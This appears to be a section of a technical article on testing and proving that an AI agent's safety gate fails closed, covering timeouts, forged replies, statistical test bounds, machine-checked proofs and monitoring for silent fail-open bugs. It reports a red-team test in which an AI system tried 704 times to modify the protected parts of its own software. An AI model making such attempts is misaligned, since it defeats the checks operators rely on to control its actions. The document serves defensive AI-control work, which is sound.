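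The last test covers all other failures. Engineers should stop the gate during a check, disconnect it, delay its reply, and send unreadable or forged replies. Each time, they should confirm that the motor or tool did not carry out the action, because a logged refusal doesn't prove that the action stopped. Dobrin and Chmiel's tests include a server error, a timeout, an unreachable gate and a forged signature, and the software refused the action in each case.

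Late approvals need a separate test. Suppose a check times out and the system refuses the action, but the approval arrives while the system is waiting for a verdict on the next action. The system could then mistake the late approval for that verdict and carry out an unchecked action. Dobrin and Chmiel's approvals carry an expiry time and a number that the system accepts only once. Each approval should also identify the exact action it covers.

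### How much a clean test record proves

If each check independently has a probability *p* of exceeding its time limit, the probability that *n* checks all finish in time is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is one in a million and *n* is three million, this is about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 4.98%. Three million runs without an overrun therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the overrun rate is below one in a million. In general, *n* runs without an overrun show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

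At 0.2 seconds each, three million checks take about a week on one computer. But for a controller that makes 20 decisions a second, a rate of one in a million could still mean an overrun about every 14 hours of driving. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take the same computer 19 years. If one overrun occurs during testing, supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million.

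As with the random tests of neural networks, the runs must also be independent and resemble real use. If the wheeled robot's 81,749 decisions without an overrun were independent, they would support an overrun rate below about one in 27,000. Since they came from only 68 minutes of driving, they support a much weaker bound.

The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. Dobrin and Chmiel had an AI system try to modify the protected parts of its own software, and their gate refused all 704 attempts. Even if the attempts had been independent, this would support only a success rate below about one in 235 for the attacks tested, and a new kind of attack could succeed every time. They describe their results as evidence about the attacks they tested, not as proof that no others exist.

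For these reasons, testing can't replace a timer. Tests are mainly useful for estimating how often the timer will expire and checking that the system responds correctly when it does.

### A machine-checked proof of failing closed

Dobrin and Chmiel's proofs also cover part of their system's response to failures. The software that requests approval contains a "circuit breaker". After repeated failures, the breaker stops sending requests to the gate and refuses actions itself. After a waiting period, it lets one request through to test whether the gate is working again.

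A single function decides whether a request may go to the gate. It has three inputs: the state of the breaker (normal, refusing or testing), whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. They used Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs for every possible input within set bounds. It proved that a request can proceed in only three situations:

- The breaker is in its normal state.
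- The breaker is refusing, but the waiting period is over.
- The breaker is testing, and no trial request is under way.

The live system calls the same function that Kani checked, so the proof doesn't depend on a separate model that someone must update when the code changes. But the three inputs have only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, so an ordinary test can cover them all. Dobrin and Chmiel include such a test for computers without Kani.

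The function is also limited to determining whether to query the gate, not what to do with the reply. For information about the waiting period and the trial request, it relies on a clock and a lock that the proof doesn't cover. The tests of server errors and delayed replies provide the evidence that the actual program turns a timeout into a refusal.

A second proof, using Z3, covers more of the system but applies to a mathematical model of it. It shows that if the gate is set to fail closed and the model reports success, then the verdict was "allow" and no communication error occurred. A check also confirmed that the model includes a setting that fails open, so the theorem isn't true merely because failure is impossible in the model. One wrong setting could therefore void the guarantee, so the system should check the setting whenever it starts.

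Both proofs assume that the agent can't act without going through the gate. Dobrin and Chmiel place the gate in a separate process, put checkpoints on the routes to it, and prevent the agent from starting if the gate is unreachable. They assume that the operator's computers and signing keys are secure. An attacker who overloads the gate can still stop the agent from working, which is dangerous if someone depends on the agent.

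### Signs of failure during operation

A rising share of abstentions is often the first sign that a budget no longer fits. The cause may be a new version of the verifier, a planner that has started to propose more complicated actions, a slower computer, or an attacker. Suppose a gate makes 10,000 independent decisions a day and normally abstains on about 100 of them (1%). Chance alone would rarely push that number above 130, so 150 abstentions in a day are worth investigating. The log should distinguish step limits, timeouts, memory failures and crashes, because each has a different remedy. If nobody finds the cause, people who are tired of needless refusals may raise the limit without recalculating the deadline, or switch the gate off.

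The opposite fault, a bug that turns timeouts into approvals, is harder to notice because refusals become rarer and the system seems to work better. Operators can detect it by comparing the actions that took effect with the log of approvals, since every action should have a matching entry. Dobrin and Chmiel's system runs a background program that looks for actions that bypassed a checkpoint. Operators can also regularly submit a harmless action designed to exceed the budget, and raise an alarm if the gate approves it.

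A third sign is that two copies of a gate reach different verdicts on the same action. One cause is rounding. In the standard arithmetic most computers use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the rule is that a result must not exceed 0.6, the verdict depends on the order of addition. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add a neural network's numbers in different orders.

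At VNN-COMP 2025, tools submitted inputs that supposedly made a network break a rule. Kaulen and colleagues report that some of the outputs listed with these inputs differed from those of onnxruntime, the program the organisers used to run the networks. The organisers ignored the listed outputs and judged each case by what onnxruntime computed. The equivalent for a gate is to test with the same software and type of processor that the deployed system uses. The verifier should also allow for rounding errors, so that it never approves an action whose safety margin is smaller than those errors.

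Rewriting a gate in another programming language can change its verdicts too. When Dobrin and Chmiel translated theirs from Python to Rust, both versions gave identical output on 1,000 test requests, apart from fields expected to differ, such as timestamps. After deployment, they began replaying a full set of test requests against the live system every day. The first replay found nine differences that the sampled tests run at each code change had missed, including some in decisions and in the handling of malformed requests. When the versions disagree, the safe response is to refuse the action until engineers know which version is right.
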